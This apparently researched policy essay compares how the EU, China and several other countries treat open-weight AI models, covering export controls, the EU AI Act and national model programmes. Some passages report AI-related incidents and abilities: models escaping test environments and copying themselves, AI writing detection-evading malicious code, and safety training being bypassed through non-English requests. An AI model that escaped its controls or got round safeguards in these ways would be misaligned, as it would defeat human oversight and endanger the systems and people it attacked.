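The safety duties last for a model's whole life, which is awkward for open-weight developers. The European Commission expects providers to keep assessing systemic risks after release, but a developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code recognises this difficulty and encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model.

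That is probably the most developers can be asked to do under a voluntary code, but it means open-weight developers have to rely more on the tests they run before release. They can still do some monitoring afterwards by following published reports of misuse, looking at modified versions on Hugging Face and retesting their own weights when better tools appear. What they learn may change their decisions about the next model.

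The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market. For an open-weight model, a recall could stop European companies from offering it but would not delete the copies people already had.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance.

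The second set matters more for open models, because the training summary is one of the few duties that also apply to open developers. Arab 48 reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the August requests, but the Commission did not name them, so it is unclear how many of the recipients publish weights, or whether the Chinese companies were asked about safety, training data or both.

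The public part of the dispute has been about closed models. After the attack on Hugging Face, and after Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes a disagreement over whether the Act covers these incidents, since it generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. At the time of the report, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

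Penalties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This includes DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025. Its developer doesn't have to retrain it if that would be a disproportionate burden, but must explain any gaps in the information about its training data.

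By early October the Commission was still reviewing companies' answers, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism within the EU of the Commission's slow enforcement of the Act and limited resources. Mätzler was still writing about the August requests on 2 December. So far, the Commission has enforced the Act mainly by asking questions, which suits a new regulator but has not yet tested whether it can make an unwilling foreign developer answer.

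Open weights have also made it easier for EU bodies to test models. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are testing Chinese open-weight models. The research centre did not negotiate special access with the developers. It runs the models on its own secure computers and compares them with American and European models. The Commission says it doesn't plan to use the Chinese models for its own work.

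Closed models were harder to access. Earlier in 2026 the Commission met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without obtaining access, while OpenAI offered access to one of its security models unprompted (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). By October, ENISA had gained access to leading models from both companies and Google. The contrast between open and closed models supports the Act's claim that open weights provide transparency, at least for a model's abilities, but the same officials still had to write to companies to ask about training data.

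### Rights, competition and independence

The AI Act's stated aims are to promote AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Protecting rights best explains why developers of open models still have some duties. The training summary, for example, lets authors and publishers find out whether a developer may have used their work. Competition and growth better explain exempting these developers from other duties, since the Act doesn't require them to disclose more about data or testing in return.

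Technological independence has little to do with the exemption, which applies equally to Chinese and French developers. Independence matters more in the debate about what Europe should fund and buy. The Paris AI summit in February 2025 ended with a declaration in favour of open-source AI for the public. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom were not among them. Özcan and colleagues note that the text did not deal separately with the most advanced models.

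The Commission has since consulted on a strategy for open digital technology. In its response, the Centre for Future Generations lists European programmes that could support local models, including 19 publicly backed computing centres called AI Factories, the OpenEuroLLM consortium, which develops multilingual models, and InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion. It also wants governments to direct some of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing to European open-weight developers. Projects that take an open approach could also get priority for computing time at the AI Factories.

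The think tank opposes a general requirement to buy open models, because closed ones will often be better. It would instead favour European open models where control matters most, such as in cybersecurity and public services, and prefer suppliers that publish safety evaluations. That preference would lead to slightly more disclosure about open models than the AI Act does, at least for models that governments buy.

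Private buyers have other priorities. In October 2026 a leading German technology company said it was dropping Mistral for Chinese open models, LB.ua reports. The company can run these models in Germany without depending on an American service. But Mistral loses a customer, and Europe becomes a little less likely to have a strong developer of its own. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has suggested that Europe should not try to win the race for the most advanced models. If it follows her advice, European companies will probably keep choosing between American services and Chinese open models for their most demanding work.

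## How China treats open models

Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open-weight models, and until October 2026 China had no export rule specifically for them. Its AI rules dealt mainly with the output of chatbots offered to the public in China. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which requires companies to register certain technology exports and proposes licences for the largest AI models. Companies have continued to publish weights since then, but several have weakened the hacking abilities of their new models, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

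### Why Chinese companies publish weights

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese developers had to catch up using less hardware. Meinhardt and colleagues report that many began by building on Meta's Llama. By December 2025 more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful open-weight models of their own.

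The chip shortage gives Chinese companies a reason to publish their models' weights. A company needs chips both to train its next model and to answer requests to the current one, and Webster notes that Chinese companies find it hard to do both. If a company publishes the weights, others can serve the customers it lacks the chips to serve. The shortage has also led many developers to choose designs like K3's, which need less computing power for their size and are therefore cheaper to run for anyone who downloads them.

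Open weights also ease the concern that Chinese apps and APIs may send customers' data to China. Meinhardt and colleagues consider this risk much smaller if customers run the model themselves or rent it from a host they trust. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, says openness has won Chinese companies trust and users around the world but reduced their revenue.

Nobody knows exactly how many people use Chinese open models. In September 2025, 63% of new modified models on Hugging Face were based on a Chinese model. In July 2026, an official at China's industry ministry put total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). But downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because one company's servers may download the same file thousands of times.

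Researchers at these companies also want credibility among their peers abroad, and a published model earns respect more easily than a claim about a private one. Webster adds that the attention DeepSeek received showed other start-ups how an open release could help them attract investors and staff. This benefit is largest for little-known companies.

How companies make money from publishing weights is less clear. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider and can sell computing to people who like Qwen. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so they work with other companies' clouds, and DeepSeek has reportedly installed models on Chinese public bodies' machines. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a report that at least 72 local government agencies in China had built DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025. They consider the long-term prospects of all these strategies uncertain.

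The licences have changed along with the companies' position. In 2024 Alibaba limited some of its Qwen 2.5 models to research, and DeepSeek's V3 licence restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 under the permissive Apache licence, and DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Moonshot's 2026 licence for K3 is more restrictive and requires large hosting companies to negotiate.

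### What the state contributes

The Chinese government promoted open-source technology well before China had any strong language models. Its 2017 plan for AI development called for open-source collaboration between universities, companies and government. A more recent policy document encourages academic institutions, which operate under state direction, to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when judging researchers' work. Public money also funded the training of many of the engineers who build China's language models.

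DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund, got little official attention until it released its V3 model. Premier Li Qiang then invited its founder to a government symposium. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not the only cause.

Open models have since become useful to Chinese diplomacy. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and an action plan of July 2025 promote open-source AI as part of every country's equal right to develop and use AI. Beijing has made similar offers to African governments, and it contrasts its approach with American export controls and closed models. Suddenly ending open releases would therefore embarrass the foreign ministry as well as hurt companies. This is a reason to expect that any restriction would include exceptions for open releases.

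Official attention has disadvantages for the companies. According to press reports, some DeepSeek executives have faced travel restrictions. The campaign against China's large internet companies that began in late 2020 showed how quickly the government can act against an industry it had encouraged. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign that policy was about to change, but thought a serious AI incident or a threat to national security could lead the government to restrict open models quickly. They noted that Chinese policymakers were growing more concerned about misuse.

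### Xi's speech, and what might trigger a restriction

President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, a day after Moonshot unveiled K3. "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing," he said, in Webster's translation. Some observers took this as a decision to support open weights regardless of the risks.

Webster reads the speech differently, concluding that Beijing wanted both development and security and had not decided how to balance them. Xi offered four views on AI, and the one after openness was that countries should strengthen their awareness of risk and "ensure security and controllability". He ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from the 2017 plan, so it covers much more than model weights. Chinese leaders have long paired development with security, and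 a 2023 regulation on generative AI requires the state to give them equal emphasis.

Events in the same month support him, since officials were already working on restrictions when Xi praised openness. By 22 July the Ministry of Commerce had been consulting large AI and chip companies about new export controls, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* describes possible limits on both closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones.

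Webster thinks dissidents' use of downloaded models is unlikely to make Beijing restrict releases, because the state already watches Chinese platforms so closely. He argues that if discontent were widespread enough to overwhelm the state's powers of repression, the Party would be in danger with or without AI.

The other is a cyberattack on Chinese interests, which Webster considered entirely possible. Policy had not yet changed by August, when British and American testers had just found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In July, Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, made a similar prediction to Shen (2026). He said that as Chinese open models approached the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China might decide, as the United States had, that some were too dangerous to release.

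The October announcement fits the second possibility better than the first. The ministry justified its AI controls by citing the danger of attacks on infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, and did not mention dissent. It acted without waiting for a disaster. It did not stop open releases, the step both men were discussing.

### Rules for chatbots at home

China controls political content mainly by regulating services. A draft prospectus on the Hong Kong stock exchange's website summarises the main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services. Seven government bodies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm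 with the authorities.

The filing follows a procedure from an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms. The provider has ten working days after starting the service to submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, its own assessment of the algorithm and the information it proposes to make public. The authorities therefore learn more about the system than its users do.

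These duties fall on whoever offers the service to the Chinese public, so they don't cover a developer that only posts model weights on Hugging Face. But nearly every Chinese developer also wants to offer its model in China. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that the content rules then affect every stage of the developer's work, from collecting and cleaning the training text to fine-tuning. Building a separate model for foreign users would cost more, so the released weights usually contain the same political limits, as the audits of R1 found.

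A model can therefore be free to download and still politically constrained. Outside China, developers can remove the constraints, as Perplexity did by retraining R1, and a business that uses a model to write code may never notice them. In China, a company that used Perplexity's version to run a public chatbot would be responsible for what the chatbot said. The government can tolerate the uncensored version being available to download as long as it controls the services through which most people would use it.

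### What Announcement 48 already requires

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for a longer list of others, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025). CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University. The government has often used the catalogue to control technology exports in industries where China leads, such as battery manufacturing, which it added in July 2025. It added certain algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business.

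Announcement 48 proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The additions are still a draft, but the announcement also contains a registration duty that took effect on the day it was published and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, warns companies to distinguish the duty from the draft additions, because they can already breach the duty even though the related controls are only proposals.

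The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) (MOFCOM is the Ministry of Commerce), requires exporters of any technology on the draft list to register online before they

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- allow people abroad to use technology held in China, for example through a licence;
- let a foreign owner take control of the technology;
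- do anything else that the ministry specifies later.

The rules also cover exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The exporter states the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and price. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

The rule about foreign owners has a recent precedent. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and China later forced the companies to undo the deal after a security review. ChinaTalk points out that once the catalogue is final, officials could require an export licence for such a sale even if the company had already moved abroad.

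The text has no explicit rule on whether a company must register before it publishes weights for everyone. One reason to doubt that it must is that a public download has no single recipient, country or price. But an open licence allows people abroad to use Chinese technology, and the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered open releases within a week, so at least two companies treated the duty as covering such releases.

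ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration. The ministry says it wants to learn what companies are exporting and to guard against risks in the meantime. The completed form gives officials more information about a release, but the announcement does not require companies to tell the public how they trained or tested the model.

### The three tests for large models

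The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model. That includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), the underlying source code, the architecture, and methods for training or running the model faster. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests.

| Test | Threshold in the draft | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
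| Training compute | At least 10^26 FLOP | None that a developer had released |
| Size | At least two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| World-leading ability | Among the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency | Depends on which ranking officials use |

The compute threshold is the same as California's, and no Chinese model currently reaches it. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the most training compute behind any Chinese model at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Size is a better test for China, because designs like K3's have very many weights but need relatively little computing power. K3 is 40% above the size threshold. However, a developer could easily avoid that threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. The size threshold may also cover more models each year.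 Several other Chinese developers already have models of about a trillion parameters, and The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion.

The ranking test is the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk, the draft refers to rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, at home and abroad, but names none of them, and these rankings often disagree. A cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, was the most used model on OpenRouter in October. A company can work out its model's size before training starts, but it can't know how rivals' models will rank on the day it wants to export. If it publishes the weights on launch day, there may be no ranking yet. Moonshot offered K3 as a service before it released the weights, an approach that gives testers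 time to rank a model.

Separate entries in the draft would restrict the export of models based on their training data. Models trained on "core data", which Colville describes as data whose leak could gravely threaten political security, the economy or the public interest, could not be exported. Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence. One exception applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing it. Another covers important data that the public can lawfully obtain. The restrictions would apply even if the data never left China, because a model can retain information from it.

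### What would count as an export

The draft treats the same model differently depending on how foreigners access it. The table covers models that meet one of the three tests. It follows the ministry's explanation of 16 October, which the news site IT Home (2026) reprinted in Chinese.

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, an app or a website | No export licence |
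| As a lightweight version on their own device | No export licence |
| From weights that are already public | No export licence |
| From weights that the company is publishing for the first time | Licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically |
| From the company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, automatic if officials consider the risk fairly controllable |
| From a private copy for one customer abroad | Licence, with no automatic route promised |

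The exclusion for public technology covers a model's weights only after a company has published them. Anyone may then copy the weights without a Chinese licence, but the company would need the automatic licence to publish them in the first place. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final.

Releasing a model publicly would also be easier than selling a private copy to one foreign bank. This makes more sense if officials value the influence that open models bring and want to see what companies sell privately than if they aim to keep technology from foreigners, since a hostile government could download the public version. A hosted service would need no licence, so a company that wanted to avoid dealing with the ministry would keep its weights private and sell access.

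The effect of the automatic licence depends heavily on how quickly the ministry issues it. The ministry says exports will basically be able to go ahead as soon as a company reports them. A Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher, writing in the state newspaper Global Times (2026), calls this "immediate approval upon filing". Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found no established procedure for licensing technology this way. China has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and these usually take ten working days. A similar wait would inconvenience a company about to launch a model but would hardly stop it. Ordinary licences can do far more damage. In 2025 the ministry held up the world's supply of rare earths by processing applications slowly.

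Colville gives an example of how uncertain the boundary is. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes AI models run faster. It isn't a model, but the draft covers methods for speeding up a leading model, and DeepInfer works with the model that ranked first on OpenRouter. If the final catalogue keeps this wording, DeepSeek might need a licence to publish DeepInfer.

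### The ban on attack tools

The automatic licence would not help a company whose technology is on the prohibited list. That list includes AI that can write malicious code, alter it to avoid detection and attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, if these abilities pass certain thresholds. Colville adds that the tests include whether the AI can escape from a closed test environment and copy itself. AI that helps people find software faults would need only a licence, presumably because defenders use it too.

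*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, describes automatic licensing as a possibility only for restricted technologies. So if officials decided that a general-purpose model was also an attack tool, its developer could not lawfully publish the weights. It is hard to predict whether they would. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to consider both what a technology does and what its makers designed it for, and a chatbot that is good at hacking could count as an attack tool by the first test but not the second.

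This ban comes closer than anything else in the draft to the safety argument against open weights. It applies to a dangerous ability whatever the model's size or ranking, and it applies before release, while the developer can still address it. But it doesn't protect anyone from models that are already public, including GLM-5.3. The listed targets, such as core government systems, suggest that the ministry worries more about attacks on states than about theft from ordinary people.

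The consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries had not issued a final catalogue by 20 November, when Akin said that the list of controlled technologies and the range of activities that companies must register were both unsettled. The licences, the automatic route and the ban are therefore still proposals, although the registration duty is binding.

### What companies have done since October

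On 22 October a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing models and authorising their use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval in its headline, but the post it quotes refers to registration. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the post did not name the models, the destination countries or any individual permits.

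MiniMax confirmed part of the account, telling Reuters that it had registered the open release and foreign licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Both companies finished within a week of the announcement, so registration can be quick. But state media had good reason to publicise two easy cases, and neither company is known to have registered a model near the draft's limits.

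Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released new models with weaker offensive hacking abilities and stronger defensive ones. Tencent removed some offensive hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm.

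The proposed ban is the obvious explanation, because it gives developers a strong reason to stay below the thresholds, but it probably isn't the only one. Z.ai had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared. CrowdStrike's report on hackers who used DeepSeek came out at the end of October. In early November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. Companies had several reasons to be careful, and it isn't possible to say how much each one mattered.

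It is also uncertain how much safer the new models are. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material from the training text was a good compromise between cost and effect but could not eliminate the risk. Hacking ability is hard to remove this way because it draws on ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep. Outsiders with the weights can at least retrain a model and see how much of the ability comes back.

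Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its newest Qwen flagship is the clearest case of a Chinese company becoming less open. Some of its models already exceed two trillion parameters, and the larger ones it plans would all need a licence under the draft. But the draft promises an automatic licence for publishing weights, so Alibaba had little to fear unless it doubted that promise or thought its model might count as an attack tool. Alibaba also has a large cloud business, and customers who can't download the model have to rent it. The company had hinted at a more closed approach before October. I think revenue explains the decision at least as well as regulation does, and the draft made the decision slightly easier by not requiring licences for hosted services.

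### Three readings of Beijing's aims

The evidence so far is against the fear, voiced by some commentators in October, that Beijing was about to close its open models. The government promised to license open releases automatically and advertised the registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax as proof that business could go on as usual. It would have done neither if it wanted to end open releases. Moonshot also published the weights of K3.1 Pro three weeks after the announcement. The fear had some basis, since the July talks had covered open weights and models still in development, the size threshold already covers the best Chinese models, and Alibaba then held back its flagship. It would become plausible again if the final catalogue left out automatic licensing.

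A second interpretation is that Beijing wants to protect intellectual property. ChinaTalk explains the controls on large models, chip design and computing clusters this way, and quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi linked intellectual property to national security. The ranking test supports this interpretation, as does the catalogue's history as a list of industries in which China has an advantage.

This reading doesn't fit published weights well, because publishing them gives away much of what a company would want to protect. The controls also don't cover API access, which is enough for distillation because it needs only a model's answers. When the Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations against Moonshot in July, it argued that companies in both countries use distillation (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The draft protects the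 intellectual property that Chinese companies keep private even when they publish weights, such as their training methods and source code. This protection would matter most when a foreign company tried to buy a Chinese developer or license its methods.

The third reading is that Beijing has given itself the power to intervene and hasn't decided when to use it. Colville calls this "regulatory leverage". Officials could later delay or block the release of a particular model without writing a new rule, and they would already have records of what each company exports. Thorbecke largely agrees. The Global Times article defends China against this suspicion, calling the revision routine and saying that foreign media exaggerated the controls while ignoring how much remained open.

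This reading explains the most, including the unusual registration scheme, the vague ranking test and the combination of broad coverage with easy permission. It also agrees with Webster's view in August that the government had not decided how to balance openness and control. Its weakness is that it would fit almost anything officials did later, from approving every release to blocking one.

The ministry's decision in a hard case would make these readings easier to tell apart. Suppose a Chinese company wanted to publish the weights of a three-trillion-parameter model that was nearly as good at hacking as the best American ones. If the ministry licensed it within days, the controls on open weights would be little more than a registration requirement. If it refused because of the model's hacking ability, preventing misuse would be the likely motive. If it refused without giving a safety reason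 but let foreigners use the model freely through an API, protecting China's lead would be the better explanation.

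## Countries that rely on models made elsewhere

Most countries have no company that can train a leading model. Their businesses and ministries can pay for access to a closed American or Chinese model, or they can download an open-weight one. With a downloaded model, they can keep sensitive data in the country and adapt the model to their own language, two of the benefits the OECD lists for open weights.

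A country that downloads a model also takes on its developer's decisions. The developer chose the training text, which affects how well the model handles Thai or Tamil, and decided which political subjects the model avoids and which requests it refuses. According to Thian, in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, most global models get their safety training in English, and people commonly bypass it by making harmful requests in another language. A country can change some of these decisions through fine-tuning, but it has to discover them first.

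### Singapore's change of base model

AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, as part of a S$70 million government scheme. In a 2025 speech, the minister Tan Kiat How described SEA-LION as a base model grounded in the region and not as a competitor to the frontier models (*Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). That same week, TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported that the programme had switched from Meta's models to a Chinese one.

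AI Singapore did start using Qwen as a base for its SEA-LION models. *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance in* (2025) names Qwen3-32B as the base of one version, and the model card for the May 2026 version, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, names Qwen3.6-27B. Singapore depends on foreign base models but not on any single one, so it is misleading to call this a switch from one supplier to another. Thian lists SEA-LION versions based on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus, and AI Singapore planned to add more.

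AI Singapore's models still depend heavily on their base models. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, according to TechNode. AI Singapore trained its version on another 100 billion tokens of South-East Asian text, about 0.3% as much. It publishes its own training datasets, so outsiders can examine the data it added but not Alibaba's. For the May 2026 version, AI Singapore trained the model to imitate a much larger Qwen model, so it also inherits choices Alibaba made in building that one.

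The model card warns that the May version has "not been aligned for safety" and that AI Singapore did not test it against prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Users have to do the alignment and testing themselves, although AI Singapore offers a separate filter, SEA-Guard, trained on the region's ideas of what is harmful. The tests on the card cover language skills, cultural knowledge and following instructions, but not whether the model inherited Qwen's answers on Chinese politics. A newspaper or school that adopts the model would have to test for that itself.

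Four other governments have responded to the same problem in different ways.

| | Policy | Stated aim | What outsiders receive | Safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Gives chips to competing national models | National security and economic sovereignty | Weights, and part of the data if a team offers it | A minor part of the contest; legal duties for the largest models |
| Switzerland | Public institutions build one model | A transparent model for research, business and the public | Weights, code and the means to rebuild the training data | The developers' own tests |
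| India | Subsidises national models and permits imported ones | AI that Indians develop and that suits Indian needs | Weights of some national models | Mostly voluntary |
| United Kingdom | Tests other countries' models | Early knowledge of dangerous abilities | Some test results and the testing software | Government tests, with no power to stop a release |

### South Korea and the rule against borrowed weights

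South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a contest to build national AI models. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The ministry gives the teams computing power and drops the weaker ones after each evaluation. The goal is a model that performs 95% as well as the world's best.

In August 2026, Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said countries were starting to control exports of powerful models, which made it more urgent for South Korea to have its own, for both national security and economic sovereignty (OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*). Two weeks later, American analysts Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) wrote in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that access to frontier models is "at the mercy of" Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, and cited the order that took Fable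 5 offline.

In South Korea's national AI foundation model contest, the ministry doesn't count a foreign model that a team has merely fine-tuned, according to Digital Today. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) adds that a team must train its model from scratch, with its own architecture, data and training process, though it may use open-source tools. SEA-LION's current versions would not meet these requirements.

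In January 2026 the South Korean government disqualified Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's largest internet companies, from its sovereign AI project because the model's encoder used another developer's weights (Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails to* (2026)). An encoder turns an input such as an image into numbers for the rest of the model. The day before, AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* had described a wider dispute over whether a model with Chinese open-source parts could count as sovereign. A borrowed encoder keeps working whatever its maker does later, so excluding models that use one protects South Korea's ability to train models more than its ability to use them.

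The programme is much less strict about what the teams have to publish. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) reports that the teams proposed open-source policies that would let other companies use their models commercially. In December 2025 the government planned to release the models as open source in stages, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*. SK Telecom's team promised to open its A.X K1 model and disclose "portions of the training data" (AAP's *SK Telecom Unveils A.X K1, Korea's First 500B-Scale Hyperscale AI Model*). These plans and offers don't require all teams to publish full data, training code or safety tests, so a team can satisfy the government with an ordinary open-weight release.

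Safety counts for fairly little in South Korea's national model contest. The August 2026 evaluation gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. It had no separate category for safety, though the experts gave LG credit for managing its model's risks. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The ministry is now lending each remaining team about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. If those chips ran for six months at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of the threshold. A national model would therefore probably not be subject to the safety duties unless its team used many more chips of its own.

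The results so far show how hard it is to build a substitute for imported models. Motif Technologies, a start-up that joined the contest after the first round, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. This was the highest Korean score and ranked sixth among the world's open-weight models. The best closed model scored 63, and the government said meeting its 95% goal required a score above 57 (Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026)). OhmyNews reports that the gap with the best closed model had narrowed from 19 points to 16 since the first evaluation.

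The ministry then eliminated Motif, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026). Motif had earned high marks for technical independence because it had developed its own architecture and the software that splits text into tokens, but evaluators found its model less useful in practice. South Korea might have kept Motif if it had wanted independence above all, but it also wants an AI industry, and the surviving teams had deployed their models in a web portal, factories and the armed forces.

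Renting the chips costs about 40 billion won per team for six months. Officials are considering whether to concentrate the money on a single large model, though Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* predicts that the contest will continue as planned, with two teams chosen in early 2027.

### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland chose a smaller model and opened much more of it. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They wanted to give researchers, companies and the public a model that was open to inspection and respected Swiss data protection law and the EU's transparency rules.

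Apertus comes with its weights, training code, intermediate versions and the scripts for rebuilding its training data, under the permissive Apache licence. The training text contains about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The developers left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text, even text that predated the request. They also published the charter they used to train the model's answers on controversial subjects. Foreign governments may dislike the charter, but they can read it, unlike the political instructions behind a Chinese or American model.

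No Swiss authority had to approve the release of Apertus. The developers filtered out personal data and toxic text and ran their own safety tests. Switzerland has no general AI law. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and amend existing laws where necessary. The larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, so it falls below the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models.

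Making a model fully open doesn't let its developers recall it. When someone asks the Apertus developers to remove personal data, they can't remove it from copies of the model that other people hold. They advise users to download an updated output filter every six months, but users can ignore that advice.

The other drawback is that Apertus was much less capable than the best models when it was released, so a Swiss bank that wants help with difficult programming has little reason to choose it over a Chinese model or a closed American one. It is more attractive as a base for others to build on, and Singapore has used it this way. A public model can therefore reduce other countries' dependence even if few people use it directly.

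### India's mixture of national and imported models

India subsidises domestic models and lets companies use foreign ones. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of roughly $1.2 billion over five years. The mission pays for shared computing power and supports companies that train models. Its official aim is "making AI in India and making AI work for India".

The two halves of the policy overlap in the work of the start-up Sarvam AI. The Indian government, which supports Sarvam for the sake of independence, chose it in April 2025 to build a national model. The next month Sarvam released a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. In March 2026 it published the weights of two models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, but not the full training data. Sarvam has also joined a foreign programme, Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, whose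 members pool research, data and computing power to develop open models, according to Shivam.

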